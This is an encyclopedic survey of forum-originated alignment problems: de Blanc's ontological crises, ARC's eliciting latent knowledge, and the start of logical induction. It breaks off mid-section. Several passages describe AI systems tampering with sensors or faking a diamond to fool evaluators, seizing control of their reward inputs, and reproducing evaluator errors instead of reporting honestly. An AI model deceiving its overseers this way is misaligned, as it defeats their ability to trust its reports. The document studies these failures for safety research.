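# Alignment problems from online forums that found no established academic sponsor

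## What the problems were, and what it means to have a sponsor

AI alignment is the work of building artificial intelligence that reliably pursues the goals its designers intend. Some of its older theoretical problems came from outside universities and AI companies, on the community blog LessWrong, on two research forums that developed alongside it, and at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Between about 2009 and 2020, writers there asked how an ideal agent should reason, make decisions and keep its goals when it is part of the world it reasons about. Alignment researchers call this work agent foundations.

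A few problems from online forums, such as how to build an AI system that does not resist correction, won the support of senior academics. Others stayed mostly outside the three main machine learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. These include ontological crises, which arise when an agent's goal is defined in terms of a model of the world that the agent has since replaced; logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements; and embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of their world and smaller than it. The division was never strict, and a Google team took up embedded agency in late 2025.

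### From a forum post to a technical report

LessWrong began as an offshoot of Overcoming Bias, a group blog about human reasoning that Eliezer Yudkowsky, Robin Hanson and others started in 2006. Yudkowsky moved to the new site in 2009. According to *A Brief History of LessWrong*, activity fell in 2015 and 2016 and recovered after a team under Oliver Habryka rebuilt the site in 2017. Yudkowsky also founded MIRI, which began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute and aimed to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. Around 2003 it shifted its focus to alignment. It then worked mainly on explaining the problem and building a community around it, and turned to full-time technical research in 2013.

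In March 2015 MIRI opened its own forum for that research. MIRI's *Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum* (2015) described it as a place for technical discussion of the problems in MIRI's research agenda. The Alignment Forum replaced it in October 2018 and had a wider remit. Raymond Arnold's *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta* (2018) called agent foundations one paradigm among several. Habryka's *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (2018) explained that every post on the new site also appeared on LessWrong, that members could promote good LessWrong posts to the Alignment Forum, and that people whose posts were often promoted became candidates for membership. In a passage quoted in the EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* entry, the founders wrote that twenty years earlier they might have built a conference or a journal instead, but they expected a forum to provide faster and fuller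 peer review.

The history of one problem is unusually well documented. The problem is whether two computer programs that read each other's source code can cooperate in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma without leaving themselves open to exploitation. In that game, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. MIRI's *Robust Cooperation* (2014) dates the start of the work to December 2011, when Vladimir Slepnev, a Google engineer, posted a formal model of a decision theory that had come from LessWrong. Two months later, Nisan Stiennon, a Stanford graduate student, applied the model to cooperation. Patrick LaVictoire, a mathematics postdoc, then tried to formalise a related theory and got little response, so when he was in the San Francisco Bay Area for a workshop in July 2012, he tracked down Yudkowsky,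 Stiennon and several others to discuss it. Slepnev found a fatal flaw in August 2012, LaVictoire patched it in September, and a MIRI workshop in April 2013 produced the central result.

LaVictoire posted the draft on LessWrong that June. Kenny Easwaran, a philosopher at the University of Southern California, found a problem in a minor proof at a second workshop, and another participant found a gap in December. The preprint went up in January 2014. MIRI reported in *New Paper* (2014) that a workshop at the AAAI-14 conference had accepted a shortened version. The work received criticism, some of it severe, but nearly all of it came from engineers, graduate students and MIRI staff who already cared about the question.

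A forum-originated problem is one that people first posed or mainly developed on these sites before any peer-reviewed paper. The label is approximate, because several of the problems were first stated in full in institute reports. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) lists six supporting papers, on corrigibility, decision theory, logical uncertainty, reasoning about smarter agents, world-models and value learning. The overview did not appear in a Springer anthology until 2017. Some of the questions also have academic precursors. Logicians, for example, were assigning probabilities to sentences by the 1950s. The habit of posting first has lasted. LessWrong's *Agent Foundations* index, which runs to September 2026, consists largely of forum posts, with a few links to preprints and conference proceedings.

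### The ideal agent that stands outside its world

The agenda starts from a standard picture of rational action, which has three parts. A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. A prior assigns a weight to every hypothesis before any evidence arrives. Bayesian updating then multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability the hypothesis gave to the observed evidence, and rescales the weights so they add up to one.

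Suppose an agent faces a box with two buttons and a lamp, and its utility is the number of times the lamp lights. Under one hypothesis the wiring is straight, so button A lights the lamp nine times in ten and button B once in ten. Under the other the wiring is crossed and these probabilities are reversed. The shortest program describing the straight box is 3 bits long, and the shortest for the crossed box is 5 bits. A simplicity prior halves the weight for every extra bit, so the weights are 1/8 and 1/32, or 80% and 20% after rescaling. Pressing A has an expected utility of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, against 0.26 for B. The agent presses A and the lamp stays dark. The new weights are 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, which rescale to 31% and 69%. B now has the higher expected utility, about 0.65 against 0.35 for A.

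AIXI, a model that Marcus Hutter published in 2000, does this with every computable environment instead of two kinds of wiring, and it plans over many turns. Ray Solomonoff had worked out the predictive half in 1964. No computer can run AIXI, because no algorithm can finish working through all possible programs. It is useful as a definition of ideal behaviour.

Two features of the definition bothered MIRI's researchers. The first is that AIXI sits outside its environment. It receives inputs and sends outputs, but its hypotheses about the environment don't include AIXI itself as something the environment contains and could damage. The second is that AIXI maximises a reward that arrives through its inputs. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argued in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* that agents that do very well by this standard would tend to seize control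 of their own observations. In the example, such an agent would shine a torch at the light sensor.

### Highly reliable agent design

MIRI called the core of its programme highly reliable agent design, or HRAD. The case for it rests on an analogy with chess. In 1950, Claude Shannon described ideal play as a search through the tree of all possible moves. Nobody can build the full tree, but without the idea of one it is hard to say what a practical chess program approximates, or why anyone should trust it. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar description of general intelligence before powerful systems existed. They divided the task into four topics.

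The first problem, realistic world-models, is to do for an agent inside the world what Solomonoff did for one outside it. A solution would specify which environments contain a given agent, what a simplicity prior over those environments looks like, and how to score the agent's performance. A related problem is how to locate the things a goal refers to in the agent's model of the world. For example, a designer might specify a goal in terms of diamonds and carbon atoms when the model is some arbitrary program, and would then need a way to find the atoms in that program.

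The standard example in decision theory is a deterministic agent that plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Ordinary causal reasoning holds the copy's move fixed and recommends defection. But the copy runs the same program and will make the same move, so both defect and do worse than if they had cooperated. A better theory must work out what would happen if a program gave an output that it does not in fact give. It must also handle near-copies, such as the same algorithm in another programming language or one that matches the agent 98% of the time.

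Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows but would take too much computation to work out. Soares and Fallenstein imagined a complicated machine that drops a ball into one of two chutes. A reasoner may know how every part of the machine works and still not know which chute the ball will fall into. Standard probability theory can't represent this uncertainty, because it assumes that a reasoner knows all the logical consequences of its hypotheses.

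The last topic, trust in similar or stronger agents, is called Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. An agent that designs a smarter successor cannot predict its every move, because if it could, the successor would not be smarter. The agent therefore needs general grounds for trust. The natural argument is that the successor reasons as the agent does, and the agent's reasoning is sound, so the successor's reasoning is sound too. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem blocks this argument for agents that rely on formal proof. A sufficiently strong consistent system cannot prove its own consistency, so an agent using that system cannot prove that a successor using the same system is sound.

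Soares and Fallenstein said they chose problems that people could make progress on immediately, that mattered for alignment in particular, that nobody could safely hand over to an AI system, and that were "uncrowded". They left out program verification, although it is useful, because an active community was already studying it. MIRI selected its problems partly because few other researchers worked on them, so the shortage of academics in the area was to some extent by design.

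### What a sponsor supplies

An academic sponsor is an established researcher who works on a problem under their own name, supervises students on it and argues for it to peers. This definition is deliberately strict, so Easwaran's help at a workshop does not make him a sponsor of robust cooperation, and a foundation that pays salaries is not a sponsor either.

The most obvious thing a sponsor brings is students, and supervising them may matter more than having many of them. In 2016 the funder Open Philanthropy wrote about a grant to MIRI, which it described as outside mainstream academia. Open Philanthropy's technical advisers thought a supervised graduate student would get substantially more done in the same time than an equally able one working alone. Sponsors also bring grants. Open Philanthropy expected MIRI's research to attract less money from traditional sources than most other work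 the funder could support, and counted this as a reason to give.

A sponsor's knowledge of the literature is less visible but matters in review. ICML reminds its reviewers that judgments of originality and significance often depend on how a paper compares with prior work. An author who learned a subject from forum posts may not know which prior work a reviewer has in mind. A sponsor can also make an odd-looking question credible by restating it as a variant of one that colleagues already respect.

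Sponsorship also bears on access to reviewers, for which ICLR recently published figures. About 20% of submissions to its 2026 conference had no author qualified to serve as a reviewer. According to *Submission policies for ICLR 2027*, the organisers rejected a quarter of these without review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with an author on the programme committee. For 2027, ICLR limits each author to one such paper. The organisers say that many of these papers were plainly poor or machine-written, so the gap in acceptance rates doesn't measure prejudice against unsponsored work.

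### How conferences choose papers

The main conferences ask reviewers similar questions about whether a paper is correct, clear, new and important. ICLR's organisers call correctness mostly objective and significance "entirely subjective", a matter of a research community's shared taste. Reviewers are most likely to fault a paper on an unfamiliar problem for its significance.

None of the three conferences excludes theory in its written rules, but some of their guidance favours experiments. NeurIPS, in its 2026 guidelines, tells reviewers not to penalise a theory paper for lacking experiments, and to credit a rigorous new framework as well as progress on a problem the community already studies. ICLR's 2026 reviewer guide accepts theoretical findings and does not require state-of-the-art results. However, both sample reviews in that guide focus on experiments, and ICML's rating scale lists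 weak evaluation as a possible reason for rejection.

A well-motivated question with only a partial answer is harder to publish, and forum posts often took that form. NeurIPS has a category for ideas too large to validate in one paper, but those papers must meet a higher bar for novelty and significance and still need strong support. ICML's position-paper track accepts arguments about research priorities, but technical work must go to the main track. These rules all date from 2026, so they are a better guide to what such a paper would face today than to what it faced in 2014.

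Smaller venues are more open to this work. The Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI) welcomes papers that connect separate fields, as well as papers arguing that the community is pursuing the wrong outcome. It counts rigorous proofs as evidence alongside experiments, according to its *Instructions for Reviewers and Area Chairs*. The Conference on Learning Theory (COLT) focuses on theory and treats experiments as optional, according to its *Call for Papers*. COLT also publishes unsolved problems, though it asks for well-formulated ones in learning theory, according to its *Call for Open Problems*. TARK, a biennial meeting on rationality and knowledge, brings together logicians, economists, philosophers and computer scientists. Logic conferences judge proofs by the standards of logic, and one of them, Interactive Theorem Proving, published a paper by MIRI's Benya Fallenstein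 and Ramana Kumar in 2015. Papers at these venues reach fewer of the people who build AI systems.

### Three explanations, and how to tell them apart

Why, then, did some forum-originated problems stay outside? There are three main candidates.

| Explanation | What it holds | Evidence that would favour it over the others |
|---|---|---|
| No senior champion | The ideas were sound and publishable, but no established researcher carried them to peers | A problem spreads soon after a senior researcher adopts it, with its content little changed, while comparable problems without one stall |
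| Poor fit | The work was sound, but the main conferences reward a different kind of result | Specialist venues accept the work; senior co-authors do not get it into the main conferences, but recasting it as a standard learning problem does |
| Weak ideas | The problems were vague, unimportant for real AI systems, or beyond the proposed methods | Experts who study the work closely find errors or little value; sympathetic researchers try it and leave; nobody builds on the results |

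A problem's merit, its fit with academic conferences and its lack of a sponsor are hard to separate in practice. A senior researcher may avoid a problem because it looks unpromising, in which case the lack of a sponsor is a symptom of weak ideas. But if supervision improves research as much as Open Philanthropy's advisers thought, a problem without a sponsor will produce weaker papers, which critics will then treat as evidence against the problem. A reviewer who marks a paper down for significance may mean either that the question does not suit the conference or that it is not worth asking.

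Absence from a conference is also poor evidence of rejection, because people who treated a forum as their journal may never have submitted anything. MIRI, which has since closed its agent foundations team, made its own choices about what to publish, and these may explain some absences. The most useful cases are therefore those in which only one thing changed, such as when the same mathematics gained a new senior co-author or the same authors went to a different venue.

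## Ontological crises: keeping a goal when the world-model changes

Suppose an engineer builds an agent to keep a room at a steady temperature, and describes temperature to it as the movement of atoms. The agent studies physics and adopts a quantum model of the world, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. Its predictions improve, but its goal now refers to things its model no longer contains. Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) called this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is an agent's model of what the world contains.

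De Blanc worked at the Singularity Institute, later renamed MIRI, and had been discussing the idea since 2009. He considered the simple solution of defining the goal in terms of the agent's own inputs, as AIXI does, since inputs keep their meaning whatever the agent comes to believe. He rejected it because the agent might learn to manipulate its reward signal.

In 2021, another group took up much of the same problem under a new name, and it spread quickly.

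### A map from the new model to the old

De Blanc reduced the problem to an old model, for which the programmers wrote a utility function U, and a new model that the agent now thinks is more accurate. Each has a finite number of states, which the agent can't observe directly. At every step, the agent takes an action x, the model moves from its current state to the next with probabilities given by a matrix Tˣ, and the next state produces a sensor reading with probabilities given by a matrix A. Both models use the same actions and readings.

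The agent needs a utility for each new state, but its utility function U is defined only for old ones. De Blanc therefore looked for a stochastic map φ, which assigns each new state a probability distribution over old states. The utility of a new state is then the average of U over that distribution, written U∘φ.

Many maps would do this, but most would be absurd. De Blanc wanted φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how their states were labelled. If the models differed only in their labels, φ should pair up the corresponding states, and if their structures also differed slightly, φ should come close to such a pairing.

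De Blanc made "nearly" precise by borrowing bisimulation from computer science. Two systems are bisimilar if each can match every move of the other, so that an observer can't tell them apart by their behaviour. De Blanc's version is approximate and uses a second map, φ⁻¹, from old states to new ones, which need not be a true inverse. To predict the effect of an action in the new model, the agent can translate its current state into the old model with φ, apply the action there, and translate the result back with φ⁻¹. If the maps are good, the result is close to the new model's prediction. The same should hold when the new model simulates the old one, and each model should also reproduce the other's sensor readings.

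He measured closeness with the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a true distribution P and an approximation Q, it is the sum of P × log(P/Q) over all outcomes. It is zero when the two agree, and large when Q gives a low probability to something that P makes likely. Writing D for the total divergence over all the columns of a matrix, and using subscript 0 for the old model and 1 for the new, the quantity to minimise is

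Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

The first two terms score how well the old model simulates the new one, and the last two score the reverse.

### The corridor with an extra cell

De Blanc tested this on a very small world. An agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, and it stays where it is if it steps into an end wall. It can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so its utility function U is 1 for the fourth cell and 0 for the others. Then it learns that the corridor has five cells.

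He searched for the maps by hill climbing, which starts from random values and keeps making small improvements until none is left. The search can get stuck in a solution that is only locally best, so he ran it ten times and kept the best result. The fitted φ is below, with the utilities it produces in the last row.

| | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
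| Old cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The ends map to the ends, and the new middle cell maps about equally to the two old interior cells. The agent should still go to the right end, as most people would expect. The reverse map is less tidy.

| | Old cell 1 | Old cell 2 | Old cell 3 | Old cell 4 |
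|---|---|---|---|---|
| New cell 1 | 1 | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0 |
| New cell 2 | 0 | 0.715 | 0 | 0 |
| New cell 3 | 0 | 0.270 | 0.283 | 0 |
| New cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.715 | 0 |
| New cell 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

As an example of the scoring, a step right from cell 3 in the new model leads to cell 4 with certainty. The simulation of this step begins with φ, which sends new cell 3 to old cell 2 with probability 0.503. A step right then leads to old cell 3, which φ⁻¹ sends to new cell 4 with probability 0.715. The other branch goes through old cell 4 and ends in new cell 5, so the simulation gives the correct answer a probability of only 0.503 × 0.715, or 36%. For a step right from new cells 4 and 5, however, the simulation is exactly correct.

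De Blanc observed that translating from one model to the other and back nearly restores the starting state. This is true of the old cells, each of which returns to itself at least 85% of the time, but it overstates the accuracy for the new ones, since the middle cell returns to itself only 28% of the time. The error does no harm here because the goal concerns an end of the corridor, and the agent can see the ends.

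For some other goals, the method interpolates sensibly. If U had risen steadily along the old corridor, from 0 to 3, the translated utilities would be 0, 1, about 1.5, 2 and 3. But a translated utility is always an average of old ones, so no new state can be worth more than the best old state, whatever the agent discovers. And if two new states map to the same old state, they get the same utility, even where the designers would have cared about the difference.

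### Objections, and an attempt to divide the problem

De Blanc called his method ad hoc and noted that it applies only to finite models of this kind and is computationally intractable for large ones. He left open how to handle continuous models, time steps of different lengths, and replacement sensors. He said he wanted to open the subject and let others find better solutions. The paper's only reference is to an introduction to AIXI. It cites nothing on bisimulation, which would not have helped it with reviewers who judge originality against prior work.

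The paper received little discussion at first. LessWrong user jimrandomh linked to it in May 2011, in a post titled *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, which drew two comments. One commenter agreed that the problem was important but thought it raised so many hard philosophical questions that looking for specific algorithms was "doomed or at least highly premature". The other liked the idea of looking for near-isomorphisms but found much of the paper unmotivated. This commenter questioned the choice of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which gives different answers depending on which distribution is treated as the true one.

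The second complaint is a fair criticism of the writing, but the asymmetry matters less than it seems. The objective adds up both directions of simulation and always treats a model's own matrices as the truth, so swapping the labels "old" and "new" leaves the total unchanged.

Five years later, Rao Pärnpuu examined the problem at greater length in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), a master's thesis written in a philosophy department at the University of Tartu. Pärnpuu argued that writers had treated several problems as one. Some crises are changes of granularity, where the new model describes the same things in more or less detail. The easiest of these have bridge laws, which equate terms in the two theories, as physicists equate heat with molecular motion. Cases are harder when many different low-level states can realise one high-level category, as when humans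 and chimpanzees both feel pain. In the hardest cases, the old category has no counterpart in the new model. Pärnpuu gave the example of a medieval machine built to eradicate disease by killing witches, where it is difficult to say what "witch" should become once the machine learns about bacteria.

Other crises are changes of context, such as a gesture that is neutral in one culture and insulting in another. Pärnpuu thought it naive to look for a single solution to all these crises, though he suspected the parts might eventually be unified. By his classification, de Blanc's corridor is close to the easiest case, since the new model only adds detail and the sensors fix the two cells that matter most.

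Pärnpuu also attributed the lack of interest to the problem not yet being a practical one, since programmers could change a system's representation by hand when needed. A conference reviewer in 2016 would have struggled to name a working system that had this problem.

He could find little formal literature and relied heavily on a page on Arbital, a website Yudkowsky started. By then MIRI's writers were calling the problem ontology identification and had changed which part of it they emphasised. Yudkowsky suggested that if a diamond-making machine discovers protons and electrons and can't find the diamonds in its new model, it might conclude that the subatomic evidence is an illusion and try to maximise diamonds in other possible worlds. But locating "diamond" in a learned model is a problem even when the theory doesn't change.

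### Eliciting latent knowledge

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation founded by Paul Christiano, took up this version in December 2021. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. A predictor takes the camera feed and a proposed series of actions, and predicts the video that would follow. People rate the predicted videos, and the system carries out a plan whose video they like. Some plans will look good on video because they swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the video correctly, the predictor must in some sense have modelled the swap or the tampering, and the problem is to make it report this.

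An obvious approach is to train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions about what is happening, using situations simple enough for people to know the right answers. Christiano and colleagues described two reporters this could produce. A direct translator converts the predictor's variables into human ones. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator checks where the diamond is and answers "in the vault" or "out of the country". A human simulator instead answers with what a person would believe after watching the video. Both give the same answer on every training example that people label correctly, so those examples can't distinguish them. When people label an example incorrectly, the simulator fits the data better because it reproduces their mistake.

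Most of the report is a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a case where it would fail. The builder tries richer data, then penalties for reporters that are complex, slow or inconsistent, and the breaker finds a counterexample to each.

De Blanc's criterion fails in the same way. Christiano and colleagues pointed out that if someone has tampered with the sensors so that one situation looks like another, bisimulation works best when it maps the first situation to the second. Suppose the new model of the corridor includes a state in which the agent wears a headset that perfectly simulates standing at the right end. The sensor readings and the effects of every action match those at the real right end, so the method would map this state to it and assign a utility of 1. De Blanc had rejected reward signals because an agent could manipulate them, but his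 criterion has the same weakness because it compares models only by their behaviour and sensor readings. This supports the commenter's view that an algorithm was premature, although Christiano and colleagues noted that de Blanc had never claimed a solution for the worst case.

They called de Blanc's paper the first write-up of the problem they knew of, and said that anyone who found the problem important should give significant credit to MIRI researchers, who had been interested in it long before. They considered the title "narrow ontology identification", but after talking to other researchers, some of them at MIRI, they chose a new term because their focus differed and because it would mean more to an audience thinking mainly about machine learning.

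The response was much larger than in 2011. ARC ran a contest for proposals, and LessWrong's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* index lists the first winners in January 2022 and further entries and critiques over the following weeks.

Experiments followed in December 2022, when Collin Burns, Haotian Ye, Dan Klein and Jacob Steinhardt published a method that needs no labelled answers. It searches a language model's internal activations for a direction along which a statement and its negation get opposite truth values. In *Article Review: Discovering Latent Knowledge (Burns, Ye, et al)*, a LessWrong reviewer welcomed it as a new approach to ARC's problem and thought a full solution would be a far greater achievement than anything in AI safety so far. ICLR accepted the paper in 2023. But Klein and Steinhardt were professors at Berkeley, and the problem had been recast as a question about language models,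 so we can't tell how much each of these contributed to the acceptance.

Later work was more cautious. In 2023, the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that probes of this kind failed to generalise in basic ways. The nonprofit research group EleutherAI started its own project on the problem, and Alex Mallen and colleagues trained "quirky" models to give wrong answers in certain contexts, to test whether the right answers could still be recovered from the activations. All these experiments concern things for which people and models already share words, and none involves a model whose concepts have no human equivalent.

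*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) states ARC's problem formally, using causal diagrams that include the agent's decisions and its training objective. It defines an answer as truthful if it matches the world, and honest if it is the one the agent considers most probable. It then proves two results about agents that act optimally in the situations they were trained on. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that an agent can learn to predict, every such agent will reproduce the evaluator's judgments instead of answering honestly. If the evaluator would make mistakes only outside training, training may still produce an agent that reproduces the evaluator's judgments, unless something else in the method favors an honest one.

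The second theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It shows only that dishonesty is possible, and it covers only methods that don't favor one agent over another when both are equally capable. A method that examines the agent's internals could fall outside the theorem. But the theorem does confirm that the gap between ARC's two reporters is a general feature of training on feedback, not just of the diamond story.

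### When a translation is guaranteed to exist

ARC asked how to find a translation between two models. John Wentworth, an independent researcher who writes on LessWrong, had earlier asked which things in the world, or in another agent's model, correspond to the things an agent cares about. Christiano and colleagues regarded his question as essentially the same problem as ontology identification. In *Natural Latents* (2025), Wentworth and Lorell gave conditions under which a correspondence must exist.

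Wentworth and Lorell's theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who observe two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. They agree on the probability of every combination of observations, but explain them with different hidden variables, or latents. Each agent's latent must mediate between X₁ and X₂, meaning that once the latent is known, one part gives no further information about the other. Alice wants to be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses, so that the value of hers can be worked out from the value of his.

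Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's exactly when hers also satisfies redundancy, meaning that either part of the world, X₁ or X₂, determines it on its own. If each part determines Alice's latent, the two parts share that information. Bob's latent accounts for everything they share, so it must determine Alice's. Conversely, Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent, so Alice's is guaranteed to be a function of his only if each part determines it.

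Temperature is their standard example. Two well-separated portions of a gas at equilibrium give the same temperature reading, and once the temperature is known, the detailed state of one gives almost no further information about the other. This helps the agent from the start of this section. If its atomic and quantum models make the same predictions about the gas, and both explain what the portions have in common, the quantum model must contain something from which the agent can recover the temperature.

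The theorem also holds approximately, which matters because exact cases are rare. Wentworth and Lorell worked through an example in which a coin of unknown bias is flipped in two batches of 1,000. The majority result of the first batch nearly always matches that of the second, and the average remaining uncertainty is 0.058 bits. The theorem then guarantees that the coin's bias determines the majority result to within about 0.12 bits.

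Natural latents don't always exist, and a designer may care about something that isn't one. The theorem proves that a translation exists but doesn't provide a way to find it. It also requires the two models to make the same predictions about the observations in question, and a better model often replaces a worse one because their predictions differ. In de Blanc's corridor, the old model predicts that an agent starting at the left end will see the right end after three steps right, while the new model predicts that it won't. The theorem therefore can't be applied to observations that reveal the corridor's length.

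Mainstream machine learning researchers have studied the subject empirically. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), an ICML position paper, Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola argued that networks trained on different data and for different tasks are converging on a shared representation of the world. They compared which items different networks represent as similar, and found closer agreement among more capable networks. Wentworth and Lorell cite this work as evidence that concepts tend to converge in practice, and offer their theorem as a step towards explaining why.

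If the hypothesis is right, ontological crises should be milder than de Blanc feared, because a successor model will usually contain something close to the old concepts. But similarity across many ordinary inputs does little to guarantee that a goal keeps its meaning. Two networks could agree about nearly every photograph of a diamond and still differ on whether a convincing fake counts as one, which is the case that mattered in ARC's vault example.

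### What became of the question

The problem never attracted much attention under its original name. The index for LessWrong's *Ontological Crisis* tag lists about two dozen posts up to November 2025, and the most-commented one is about a bet on UFOs. Wei Dai's 2012 post on ontological crises in humans drew 69 comments, while the thread on de Blanc's paper drew two.

Citations to de Blanc are patchy too. Pärnpuu credits him with first defining the problem, and Christiano and colleagues discuss his method. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) cites him in a passage on how agents relate high-level and low-level models. Wentworth and Lorell don't cite him, and neither do Friedl and colleagues. On its *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* page, EleutherAI credits ARC with identifying the problem.

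Some academics seem to have reached related questions independently. In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane et al. (2023) argued that what people value depends on the concepts they use, so a system that infers their values without inferring their concepts will get the values wrong. They analysed this mathematically for systems that infer goals from behaviour, and their experiments suggested that people take another agent's concepts into account when interpreting its actions. The mismatch they studied is between a person's concepts and a machine's, as in ARC's version, rather than between a machine's earlier and later concepts. *The Specification Trap* (2025) is closer to de Blanc's concern with change over time. It argues that deploying AI changes what words such as "honesty" and "fairness" mean in practice, so any fixed encoding of values will stop fitting. However,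 this is a change in the world itself, whereas in de Blanc's paper only the agent's model of the world changes.

The problem was therefore renamed, and related versions of it probably arose independently. The renaming gives some support to the poor-fit explanation. Neither ARC nor MIRI was a university department, and no professor had to adopt the question before it spread. But the question now concerned networks trained by gradient descent, and experimenters could start work on it. The comparison is imperfect because ARC also offered a contest and a far more detailed analysis, and its timing was better, since by 2021 there were large models worth asking about.

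The move also left out part of de Blanc's question. Christiano and colleagues considered only straightforward cases, such as a missing diamond, where people have no doubt what the answer means. They explicitly set aside the problem of extending a goal to situations where the old concepts only partly apply, which Stuart Armstrong, another forum writer, had called model splintering. Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables, and leave what they call ontology mismatch to future work. They ask what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that matches nothing in one's own model. De Blanc's agent is in this position when its new model no longer contains atoms, and it still has to decide what to do.

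## Logical induction: probabilities for unproved mathematics

De Blanc offered his method as a first attempt at a problem that is still open. Work on logical uncertainty, one of the four topics in MIRI's agenda, did produce a finished piece of mathematics. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) defines a standard for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. It gives an algorithm that meets the standard and proves that the standard implies a long list of desirable properties. All five authors worked at MIRI, and they thanked members of its summer fellows programme and of several local discussion groups. Among problems that began on forums, this was the best candidate for entering the mainstream on technical quality alone.

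### Why probability theory demands certainty

Standard probability theory can't represent logical uncertainty, such as doubt about a distant digit of π, because it requires statement B to be at least as probable as statement A whenever A implies B. Let φ be the statement that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If φ is true, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies φ, because in logic anything implies a true mathematical statement. So φ must be at least as probable as "1 + 1 = 2", which has probability 1. If φ is false, the same reasoning applied to its negation gives φ a probability of 0. Assigning φ a probability of 10% therefore violates the requirement whether φ is true or false.

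The usual defence of the probability laws is that anyone who breaks them can be led to accept a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Suppose someone will buy or sell, for 10 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if φ is true. A bookie who has calculated the digit is certain to profit, by buying the ticket if the digit is a 7 and selling it if it isn't. By this test, anyone who hasn't worked out all of arithmetic is irrational. The statistician I. J. Good recognised this problem in 1950, and philosophers including Ian Hacking later called for a weaker test.

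Some proposals dropped the law until the reasoner had proved that A implies B, but this left open what the probability should be before then. Garrabrant and colleagues collected seventeen properties that earlier writers had wanted from a solution, and noted that no method can have them all. For example, no computable method can both become fully consistent in the limit and become certain of every general law once it has seen all the instances. Their method has twelve of the seventeen. They required only that a computer can run it and that no efficient bookie can exploit it, and derived the other ten properties.

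### A market in mathematical statements

The method treats every sentence of a formal language as a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The language could be that of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Each day the reasoner posts a price for every sentence and must buy and sell at that price. A price of 75 cents for a sentence φ on day n represents a probability of 75%, written Pₙ(φ) = 0.75.

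A deductive process supplies a growing list of theorems. In the standard example, the list on day n contains every theorem with a proof of at most n characters. A good reasoner should assign probabilities to sentences well before they appear on the list.

Traders bet against the reasoner. A trader is a program that issues buy and sell orders each day, using every price up to and including that day's. It must compute its strategy for day n in a number of steps polynomial in n, such as n² or n³. Its orders must also be continuous in the prices, so a tiny change in a price causes only a tiny change in an order. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a trader that encodes some knowledge of arithmetic and bets that the market is overconfident about Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

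| Sentence | Price | Order | Cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 = 2 | 90 cents | Buy 4 | −$3.60 |
| 1 + 1 ≠ 2 | 5 cents | Sell 3 | +$0.15 |
| Goldbach's conjecture | 98 cents | Sell 1 | +$0.98 |

The trader pays $2.47 in total. Its four shares in 1 + 1 = 2 are worth $4, and it owes nothing on the false sentence. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, it owes $1 and makes 53 cents; otherwise it makes $1.53. The trader profits either way, so these prices are mistaken whether or not the conjecture is true.

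To measure a trader's success, Garrabrant and colleagues value its holdings in every plausible world. A plausible world labels each sentence true or false in a way that agrees with the theorems listed so far and follows the ordinary rules for "and", "or" and "not". A trader exploits the market if its net worth, taken over all days and all worlds plausible at the time, never falls below some fixed amount but has no upper limit. The logical induction criterion is that no polynomial-time trader exploits the market, and a market that meets it is a logical inductor.

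The plausible worlds matter because some shares never pay out. Suppose the axioms prove "φ or ψ" but never settle either one. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for $5. Once "φ or ψ" is on the list, at least one of φ and ψ is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10. If the trader could keep buying at these prices, it would exploit the market even though none of these shares would ever pay out.

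### Pricing a distant digit of π

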